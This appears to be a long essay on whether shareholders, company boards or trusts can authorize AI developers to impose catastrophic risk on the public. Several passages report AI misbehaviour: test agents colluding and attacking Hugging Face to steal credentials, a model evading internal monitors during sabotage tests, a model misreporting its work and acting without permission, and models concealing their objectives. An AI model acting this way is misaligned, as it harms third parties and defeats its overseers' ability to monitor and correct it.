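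Thompson accepts that similar problems occur in corporate roles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as an open question whether dirty hands extend beyond politics. He concentrates on politics because the problems there are likely to be more extreme or more frequent. That is true in comparison with most companies, but it doesn't justify exempting a company whose executives talk about human extinction. His account of excuses in large organizations also applies to companies. He argues that officials should foresee that safety may suffer when there are strong incentives to finish a job as fast as possible, so they can't plead ignorance if it does. AI developers who complain that a race is forcing them to hurry have foreseen this danger, so they can't plead ignorance either.

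Still, similar problems don't show that executives need the same permission as officials. Research on policy experiments provides a better argument. In 1970, the US government and two states began an experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 households in Seattle and Denver to a guaranteed income, job counselling, both or neither (MacKay, *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments*). Thompson's *The Ethics of Social Experimentation* (1981) uses the Denver part as its case, and his 1987 book has a chapter on social experiments. Such experiments raise a milder form of the veto problem, because it is unclear whether a government that changes people's lives to see what happens needs each person's consent.

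MacKay and Chakrabarti, in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, distinguish two kinds of rights. A right to autonomy gives a person a veto over what others do within her own sphere, such as taking her blood. Political rights give her a part in collective decisions but no veto over them, so she has to pay a sales tax even if she voted against it. A legitimate government has a right to rule over taxes and welfare, and may try out a new policy on people who object. If an experiment infringes autonomy, they would allow it without consent only if the infringement is minor, obtaining consent is impracticable, and the expected social value is great enough.

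This is the most convincing reply to the Paralysis Problem, because it replaces billions of individual vetoes with a collective decision. It also fits Thompson's general view that citizens who disagree about a policy have a right to an equal voice in deciding it. He suggests that citizens may also need to change the policy or exempt some objectors. Nobody can be exempted from a risk of extinction, so the justification for imposing it has to depend more than usual on the collective decision. A 1% chance of death is also hardly a minor infringement, which leaves some doubt whether even a legitimate government may impose it.

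A company is in a worse position because, as MacKay points out, private organizations have no right to rule over anyone and must therefore take more care than governments to get people's consent. A developer can't get the individual consent of 8.2 billion people, so to decide a question of this kind for them, it needs permission from somebody who has the right to decide it. The third premise should therefore be that anyone who imposes a grave risk on the public for the public's own good, without each person's consent, needs authorization from a body entitled to decide for them. This version doesn't require the developer to be the public's agent already.

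Chemical plant operators and airlines endanger the public every day without asking, but they work under laws that limit the danger, and those laws are a form of permission. Whether AI developers have comparable permission depends on what legislatures and regulators have approved.

### Executives and the abuse of power

Thompson says people should treat a decision without democratic legitimacy as an abuse of power. This is harsh on officials, and it seems harsher on executives. An official usually starts with some legitimacy and loses it by deceiving people or exceeding a mandate, whereas an executive starts with none. Unless someone authorizes the executive to take the risk, Thompson would presumably see the decision as the act of a person with too much power rather than as a tragic choice.

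If the head of an AI company decides by himself what risks humanity should run, he is closer to usurping public power than to abusing it. A president who orders torture abuses powers that citizens gave him for other purposes. The head of an AI company gets his power from investors, employees and computers, not from citizens, so in making this decision he exercises a public power that nobody gave him. Torres (2026) uses the language of tyranny in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, and argues that AI companies profess respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

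Executives have conceded part of this. In an interview that CBS News broadcast in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that when asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and that he called for more regulation. He went further in a November 2026 post about whether AI systems should ever govern people, writing that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security (Castro, 2026). He wasn't writing about his own company's decision to build such systems. But the usual defense of that decision, that it makes the world safer than leaving the field to rivals, appeals to security, and by his standard security doesn't make up for missing legitimacy.

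This candor is to his credit, but it doesn't give him a mandate. An executive who says that nobody elected him and then trains the next model resembles Walzer's politician, who knows that what he is doing is wrong and does it anyway. For Walzer, that knowledge is a sign of a good man. Thompson is more interested in who allowed the executive to decide, and how the people he endangers could stop him.

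de Wijze would object that this mixes up two issues. He thinks Machiavelli's lessons about power apply to democracies as much as to medieval princedoms, and that democracy changes only whom politicians must answer to and whether their guilt passes to citizens. An executive without authorization could then still have dirty hands in the older sense, if the gamble really was the lesser evil. This seems right. Someone who breaks into a car to reach a hospital also does a justified wrong without asking the public, although developers can't plead a lack of time as he can. A company's decision can be a dirty-handed act in Walzer's sense if the lesser-evil claim is true, but it can't be one in Thompson's democratic sense until somebody with the standing to do so has authorized it.

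### Why judgment afterwards fails

Developers might offer to answer for the decision later. Even for ordinary wrongs, accountability often comes slowly. Dobel mentions the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, which took the United States more than forty years to put right. But in that case there was still a government to compensate the survivors, whereas human extinction would leave no one to give or receive compensation.

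The threat of punishment also stops working as a deterrent. Suppose that a developer gains *G* if its gamble succeeds and pays a penalty *F* if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability *p*. Its expected payoff is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*.

If courts survive the catastrophe, lawmakers can in principle make *F* large enough to deter the gamble. But with *p* at 1%, *F* has to be more than 99 times *G*, so a company that stood to gain $100 billion would have to face a penalty of about $10 trillion, more than any company could pay. If nobody survives, nobody can impose *F*, and the expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*G*, which is positive however reckless the gamble. Executives would lose their own lives too, which no doubt weighs with them, but each executive's life is only one of the 8.2 billion at stake.

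People also cannot learn much from gambles that succeed. A developer that ran a 1% risk of extinction with each model would have about a 90% chance of avoiding extinction through ten models, and about an even chance through 69. A developer that ran a risk of one in 10,000 each time would have a 99.9% chance through ten. After ten models, both would probably have the same clean record, and anyone who judged them by results would find it very hard to tell the reckless one from the careful one.

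Retrospective accountability could still work for catastrophes that leave working institutions behind, such as an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. It would fail after a permanent loss of control, even if everyone lived, because people could no longer enforce a judgment against the systems that had taken over. But people can always judge the gamble itself. The state can punish the man with the revolver before the gun goes off, and on the same basis it could hold a developer accountable for the risk the developer ran.

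### The bomb and the atmosphere

Scientists have faced a decision like this before. In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion would start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the planet's atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the project went ahead. On 16 July 1945 the US Army tested the first bomb in the New Mexico desert. Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a 1946 report and concluded that the reaction would lose energy too fast to spread, but they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

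Accounts differ on how much risk the project's leaders were willing to accept. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, discussed the risk years later with the novelist Pearl Buck. In her account, published in 1959, he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been greater than about three in a million. Bethe insisted that ignition was impossible and that there had never been any such probability.

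If Bethe was right and the physicists had good grounds for certainty, then as far as the atmosphere was concerned, the test was like making toast and wronged nobody. If Compton's threshold was real, he was prepared to accept up to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. That is a serious decision for one administrator, though a 1% risk of killing everyone today would mean almost 12,000 times as many expected deaths.

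The officials who ran the bomb project had public authority, which AI companies lack. The president had approved the project and Congress had paid for it, at a time when the country was at war with enemies who might build a bomb first. But the public had no information about it, very few members of Congress knew what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, because they discuss the danger openly but nobody has given them authority to take the risk.

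The physicists also had the advantage that their question had a definite answer in physics, which they could calculate with a wide margin for error. Even so, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its American designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating the chance of losing control, and no agreed limit to compare it with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the definition of acceptable risk as an unsolved question and includes affected members of the public among those who should help answer it. If Buck reported him correctly, Compton had decided what risk was acceptable without involving the public.

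## Shareholders as authorizers

When Amodei said that nobody had elected him, he presumably meant that the public had not. A company's shareholders do elect its directors, who can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so shareholders are the natural candidates for a developer's principal. They can also propose resolutions, and they lose money if the company does badly.

Shareholders' approval does a lot to justify an ordinary business decision, because the people who decide are more or less the people who bear the losses. If shareholders vote for a merger that turns out badly, most of the loss falls on them, and those who voted no bought their shares knowing that a majority could outvote them. But nearly everyone who would be harmed by an AI catastrophe owns no shares in the company.

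### What shareholders can decide

Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other large American companies, the board runs the business. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few major changes, such as mergers and charter amendments. They don't vote on products, and a developer can train a new model without asking them.

Shareholders can raise other subjects through resolutions. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, lets qualifying shareholders put a proposal on the ballot that the company sends to all shareholders. Most of these resolutions ask for a report or a change of policy. Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, explains that resolutions don't legally bind the company even if they pass, although it may face pressure to take them seriously.

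Even this power may shrink, because a September proposal from the SEC, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would abolish the rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own documents. Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

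At several companies, founders also keep control through special classes of shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) analyzes a ballot at Google's parent company, where Class B shares carry ten votes each and make up 6.9% of the shares but 58.9% of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes. In June 2026, a resolution to give every share one vote won 31.1% of the vote. Without the Class B shares, it would have won an estimated 96%, assuming that their holders all voted with the board.

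Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, gives outside investors even less say. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust generally elects most of the board. The public can buy only Class A shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". The one exception is that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

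The founders have much more power to refuse than other shareholders do. But Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board, and Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and one of its seven founders. If founders approve as shareholders what they have already chosen as executives or directors, they are only approving their own decisions.

### Resolutions on AI

Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten resolutions in June 2026, four of them explicitly about AI. The board opposed all ten, and all ten failed.

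The most popular of the four resolutions asked for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses to train AI. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in an international investor network's database, gives the wording of an earlier version, which asked Alphabet to assess risks to its "operations and finances, and to public welfare" from unethical or improper practices. The mention of public welfare shows that shareholders can raise harms to people outside the company. The board replied that its existing frameworks already provided comprehensive oversight. The resolution won 12.2% of the vote, or an estimated 37.6% excluding Class B shares.

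The pension plan of the United Church of Canada proposed another resolution, asking Alphabet to write AI oversight into the charter of the board's audit committee. In its supporting statement, in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the plan argues that poor governance could expose the company to more risk and cost more to fix later. The board answered that it already had technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once in 2025. The resolution won 3.7% of the vote. Excluding Class B shares, it won only about 11.5%, so it would have failed even without the founders' votes.

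Outside investors have sometimes been more supportive of resolutions on AI. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), a statement by a group that campaigned for the proposals, reports that 56.3% of independent votes at Meta supported a resolution on AI and misinformation, which failed because of the founder's extra votes. A similar resolution at Alphabet won 45.7% of independent votes that year, but one on the same subject in 2026 won an estimated 28.6% when Class B shares were excluded. Resolutions on climate and other social questions have also lost support, and Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) notes that large fund managers such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have reduced their backing.

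Microsoft has no founder with special voting shares. A shareholder resolution calls for a report on whether the company's checks can catch customers, such as armies, who use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the resolution won over 26% of the vote in 2025 and comes up for another vote on 8 December 2026. Most shareholders sided with the board, though they were free to overrule it.

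None of these resolutions was about whether a company should run a risk of catastrophe. Shareholders who vote against a report on misinformation haven't approved a risk of human extinction, so a developer couldn't cite their votes as permission to take one. If the resolutions had passed, the companies would have come under pressure to write reports and amend a committee's charter.

### What Anthropic told its investors

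Anthropic was much more direct about catastrophe in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. It warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

Some of the disclosures are specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company also warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations'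 real systems during cybersecurity tests, although the company found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

But companies disclose risk factors to warn investors that they might lose money. Before the filing appeared, a commentary on the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. Anthropic largely did so in the passages Ortutay quotes. For example, it warns that if the technology advances faster than its safety measures, the result could be accidents, government intervention and bad publicity that "could adversely affect our business".

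Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. That seems harsh by the standards of a share prospectus, since few prospectuses mention existential risk, but it is fairer if the question is whether investors knew enough to approve the risk. A warning that AI "could" pose an existential risk is consistent with both a one-in-a-million chance and the 10% to 25% chance that, according to Nolan, Amodei has given for AI destroying humanity. Investors cannot decide whether building the technology is the lesser evil without a rough idea of how likely that outcome is.

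### Whose complaint a buyer gives up

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Disclosure exists to let buyers waive complaints about risks they knowingly take. If the share price later collapsed after a safety incident, a buyer who had read the prospectus could hardly complain that nobody had warned her she might lose her money.

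She probably did not also waive her complaint against being put in danger. Her money is at risk only because she bought the shares, but her life would be at risk either way, so the purchase is little evidence that she accepts the danger to her life. Someone who lives under a flight path can buy shares in the airline without consenting to the risk of a plane crashing into her house. Even if an investor declared that she had studied the danger and accepted it, she would waive only her own complaint, not that of a neighbor who owns no shares.

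The purchase also doesn't clearly make her one of the gamble's authors, because a Class A shareholder neither instructs nor controls the company. In Kirby's terms, she is closer to complicit, because she knowingly supplied money for the project. Someone who buys the same shares on the stock exchange a month later is less directly connected to the project, because the money goes to the previous owner, not to Anthropic.

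Shareholders' financial stake is less of a safeguard here than it is with a merger. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but the law generally protects them from owing more. If a model carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, everything investors put into Anthropic's share sale would come to about $990 for each of the 82 million expected deaths. The prospect of losing that money might make investors careful about many things, but the amount they could lose bears almost no relation to the harm.

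Of the four conditions, shareholders come closest to meeting the one on information. They know more than most of the public, but not enough to judge whether the gamble is the lesser evil. They fail the standing condition because each speaks only for herself and her votes depend on how many shares she owns. Their answerability is also weak, since a shareholder who backed a reckless decision can sell her shares the next morning and nobody will ask her to defend the decision.

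Investors have a little more power to refuse than the voting rules suggest, because they can withhold money. If one investor sells, someone else buys her shares and training continues. If nearly all of them refused to buy, a developer would eventually struggle. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A boycott would probably have slowed the company without stopping it at once. But investors would have had to act together, and most presumably wanted to know whether the shares were worth the price.

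### Savers in pension and index funds

A defender of shareholder approval can reply that shareholders now include a large part of the public. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its first sale for individual investors. Anthropic is also due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December 2026, and funds that copy the index will then spread ownership further. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that investment products tracking the index hold over $800 billion. Some of that money belongs to people, such as teachers and nurses, who have never thought of themselves as investors in AI.

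These savers are a broader group than the people who buy shares directly, but they still aren't the public. Roughly six in ten American adults own some stock, mostly through funds and retirement accounts, and the richest tenth of households own most of it by value. Since votes are allocated by share, a saver with $1 million in a fund has a hundred times the weight of one with $10,000. Many Americans save for retirement in funds that track the S&P 500. These funds already own Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but they may have to wait at least twelve months to buy Anthropic, according to *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* (Terzo, 2026).

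Hardly anyone asks these savers what they think. An index fund buys a company's shares because the company has joined the index, and the Nasdaq-100 now admits some newly listed companies after as few as 15 trading days, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Gets Fast-Tracked Into The Nasdaq-100 Just Weeks After Its IPO* (2026) explains. A saver may therefore become a part-owner of Anthropic without hearing about it. The fund manager usually casts the votes. Some managers let certain savers choose between general voting policies, which is an improvement, but choosing a policy is very different from considering whether a company should risk a catastrophe.

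PensionBee, a British pension provider, surveyed its customers about a resolution calling on Amazon to set up a committee of independent directors on AI risks. Actuarial Post's *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address concerns over AI* reports that 45% of the customers supported it, compared with 10% of the votes at Amazon's meeting. 45% isn't a majority, and the comparison is rough because PensionBee's customers are only a small part of the public whose savings Amazon's shareholders manage. Still, the gap gives some reason to doubt that fund managers vote as savers would.

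Even a manager who follows savers' wishes on most things has a limited mandate. In Coady's example, a creditor who hires a debt collector hasn't agreed to torture. Similarly, a nurse who pays into a pension to retire at 67 hasn't agreed to a risk that nobody will be alive by then.

A better argument for index funds is that they own a slice of nearly every large company. A catastrophe would ruin all of their holdings at once, so they have a financial reason to restrain a reckless developer, which its founders may not have. This could make them useful watchdogs, but they would be protecting the value of a portfolio, and people with no savings matter to that value only as workers or customers.

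Those people are most of the risk-bearers. They include nearly all children, adults who live from one payday to the next, and the farmer in Bolivia. Even if a billion people had savings in funds that owned AI developers, more than seven billion would not.

In theory, a company could close this gap by giving every living person one voting share and letting them decide. Their decision would have real authority, but that authority would come from everyone in danger having an equal vote, as in a world referendum, rather than from owning shares.

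## Company boards and the bodies that appoint them

A developer's directors make most of its decisions or choose the executives who do, so its shareholders decide little. Directors of an ordinary company owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so they seem poorly suited to authorize a risk to everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to fix this by giving their directors duties that go beyond investors. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. If its directors really serve everyone, perhaps they can accept a risk on everyone's behalf.

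### Boards with a duty to the public

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which combine profit with a stated public benefit. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. But directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. A farmer in Bolivia therefore can't sue an AI company's directors for ignoring her interests, even if they have to consider them.

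OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later set up a business under its control. When OpenAI proposed to end that control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions of the final deal. The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

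Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit's directors also owe fiduciary duties to its "public beneficiaries", and the committee is promised an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The effect of these rules depends on what counts as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the term. If training a more powerful model counts as a business decision with some safety aspects, directors might still weigh profits when they make it.

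Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees select members of the company's board and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says the trustees also advise directors and executives on increasing the benefits of AI and reducing its risks. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. One recent appointee is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

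Before Anthropic's share sale, PitchBook (2026) treated the Trust's survival and the founders' control as open questions. The prospectus shows that the Trust survived and the founders kept their voting majority on most other matters. So the trustees can choose directors whom the founders wouldn't have chosen, while the founders, if they agree among themselves, can block most other things shareholders might want. The ordinary public benefit form allows Anthropic's directors to weigh investors' interests against safety, which OpenAI's directors must not do.

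### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The best-known test of such a board came before any of these conditions existed. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four, the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written memos about Altman. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker's account of these memos includes a list of alleged patterns of behavior that begins with "Lying".

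The directors had the legal right to remove Altman. They held no shares in OpenAI and had no duty to investors that outweighed its mission. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Within five days Altman was back, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

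According to that letter, the directors had told the company's managers that letting OpenAI collapse "would be consistent with the mission". That might have been true, because a board with a duty to humanity can't assume that humanity needs its company to survive. The board had the power to say no to OpenAI, but using it put the company at risk of collapse. If the staff had then moved to Microsoft, they would probably have built much the same systems under directors with no duty to humanity.

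Altman's dismissal was an imperfect test, because the directors were removing an executive, not refusing to release a dangerous model. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained themselves badly, which made it easier for employees to side with Altman. A board that published alarming test results and then stopped one release might have had much more support.

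The episode also raised doubts about how much the directors knew. Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors found out at the same time as the public and didn't authorize the release in any useful sense.

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's restructuring effort back to the crisis. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was still "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

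### OpenAI's safety committee

There is now some evidence against Weissman's view. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging but notes that OpenAI hasn't said when or why the committee used these powers.

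The group is more worried about the committee's independence and resources. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board, although OpenAI had promised a second such director by late October. Two directors who had recently joined both boards ran companies that were prominent OpenAI customers.

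An incident that summer showed that AI models can cause harm before they are released. During internal cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents stole credentials and copied private code. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". OpenAI realized that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

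It is not publicly known whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Its clearest power is to halt a release, and these models had not been released. A board that approves only finished products may be asked too late, because a system that can escape its developer's control is dangerous as soon as the developer runs it. To authorize that kind of risk, directors would have to approve the training and testing beforehand, with some idea of what might go wrong.

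### Thresholds the companies set for themselves

Developers publish policies that set the capability levels at which they will take stronger precautions. OpenAI (2025) described a process in which a Safety Advisory Group of staff assesses risks and advises the company's leaders, while a board committee oversees major releases. The company therefore writes the thresholds, tests its models against them and judges whether its precautions are good enough.

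OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back larger runs for longer and added safeguards. An earlier model tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time in a test designed to elicit such attacks, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient and released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

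OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. This candor makes it easier for outsiders to argue with the decision, but they had no part in making it. Not For Private Gain also objects that OpenAI's policy was supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before one existed. OpenAI was instead working them out for a model it had already built.

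Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was more capable than earlier ones but less honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision after the Journal's story, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

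This is good evidence that a developer can refuse to release a model it has already paid to build. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a partly commercial reason to withhold it. A model that customers loved but that endangered everyone else would be a harder case. The people who made the decision worked for OpenAI and relied on its tests. They answered to its leaders and, through the committee, to the nonprofit's board. If they had released the model, no outsider could have required them to justify the release to a body with power to overrule them, unless a government intervened.

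Anthropic's threshold concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research, which matters because a company that improves its models faster may have less time to notice and fix dangers. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described a significant speed-up, though still less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version, where it considered it plausible that the speed-up had passed a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

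On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

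The timing suggests that outside review may have helped, though Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion without it. Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast is also more cautious than waiting for proof. Still, the company decided what the threshold meant and when it applied, and it made the announcement in a document written for investors. Reaching a threshold triggers whatever the company has promised to do, which the company can revise, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in whether to continue.

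Companies can also disagree about what safety requires. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own systems, but the same people were at risk from both, and how much danger they faced depended on two separate private judgments.

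### Outside evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems similar to what its own staff have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be "publicly accountable" but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see the evidence and share their conclusions, and they shouldn't own shares in the company they are evaluating. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

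In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers, which is a real danger if a race is part of the problem. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe their effect, so readers knew that important evidence was missing but had to trust METR about what it showed.

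OpenAI's program, which began in November, is narrower. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have a separate task:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
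- Transluce has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

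Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

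The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the assessors' findings without redactions, according to *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. This access could matter more than the public reports, because directors who once learned of a product from Twitter would have evidence that didn't come only from the executives they oversee. The assessors still aren't authorizers, because they can't stop a training run and nobody has appointed them to accept a risk for others.

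### A duty to humanity and a mandate from humanity

Even a board that had all the information it wanted and could stop any project without losing its staff would lack a mandate. A duty to benefit people gives directors a goal, but only those people can give them a mandate to decide on their behalf. Hospital directors must run the hospital for the good of its patients, but they can't test a dangerous drug on patients without their consent, however promising the directors think it is.

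OpenAI's mission names humanity as the beneficiary, but OpenAI's founders wrote it. Anthropic's trustees may care about people in Bolivia, who had no part in choosing them and can't remove them. In Thompson's terms, people share no guilt for what a board does for their benefit but not in their name, because they didn't approve it.

The attorney general of Delaware comes closest to being a representative. The Delaware Department of Justice says that she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under state law, and that in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity". The law gives a public official the job of enforcing a charity's purpose because its beneficiaries often can't sue it. But only Delaware's voters elect her, and the state has about a million residents, or roughly one in every 8,000 people alive. She can hold OpenAI to its promises, which are valuable, but her decision not to object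 to its corporate structure didn't give it permission to endanger anybody.

A defender of boards can accept all this and still argue that well-informed directors would protect outsiders better than a vote would. Most voters know little about how developers test their models, and many would have to rely on advertising or party loyalty. A national electorate might also accept a global risk because its members would get most of the benefits. Directors with a duty to humanity must at least consider foreigners' interests, and they can study confidential evidence and act within days. People already leave interest rates to central bankers for similar reasons.

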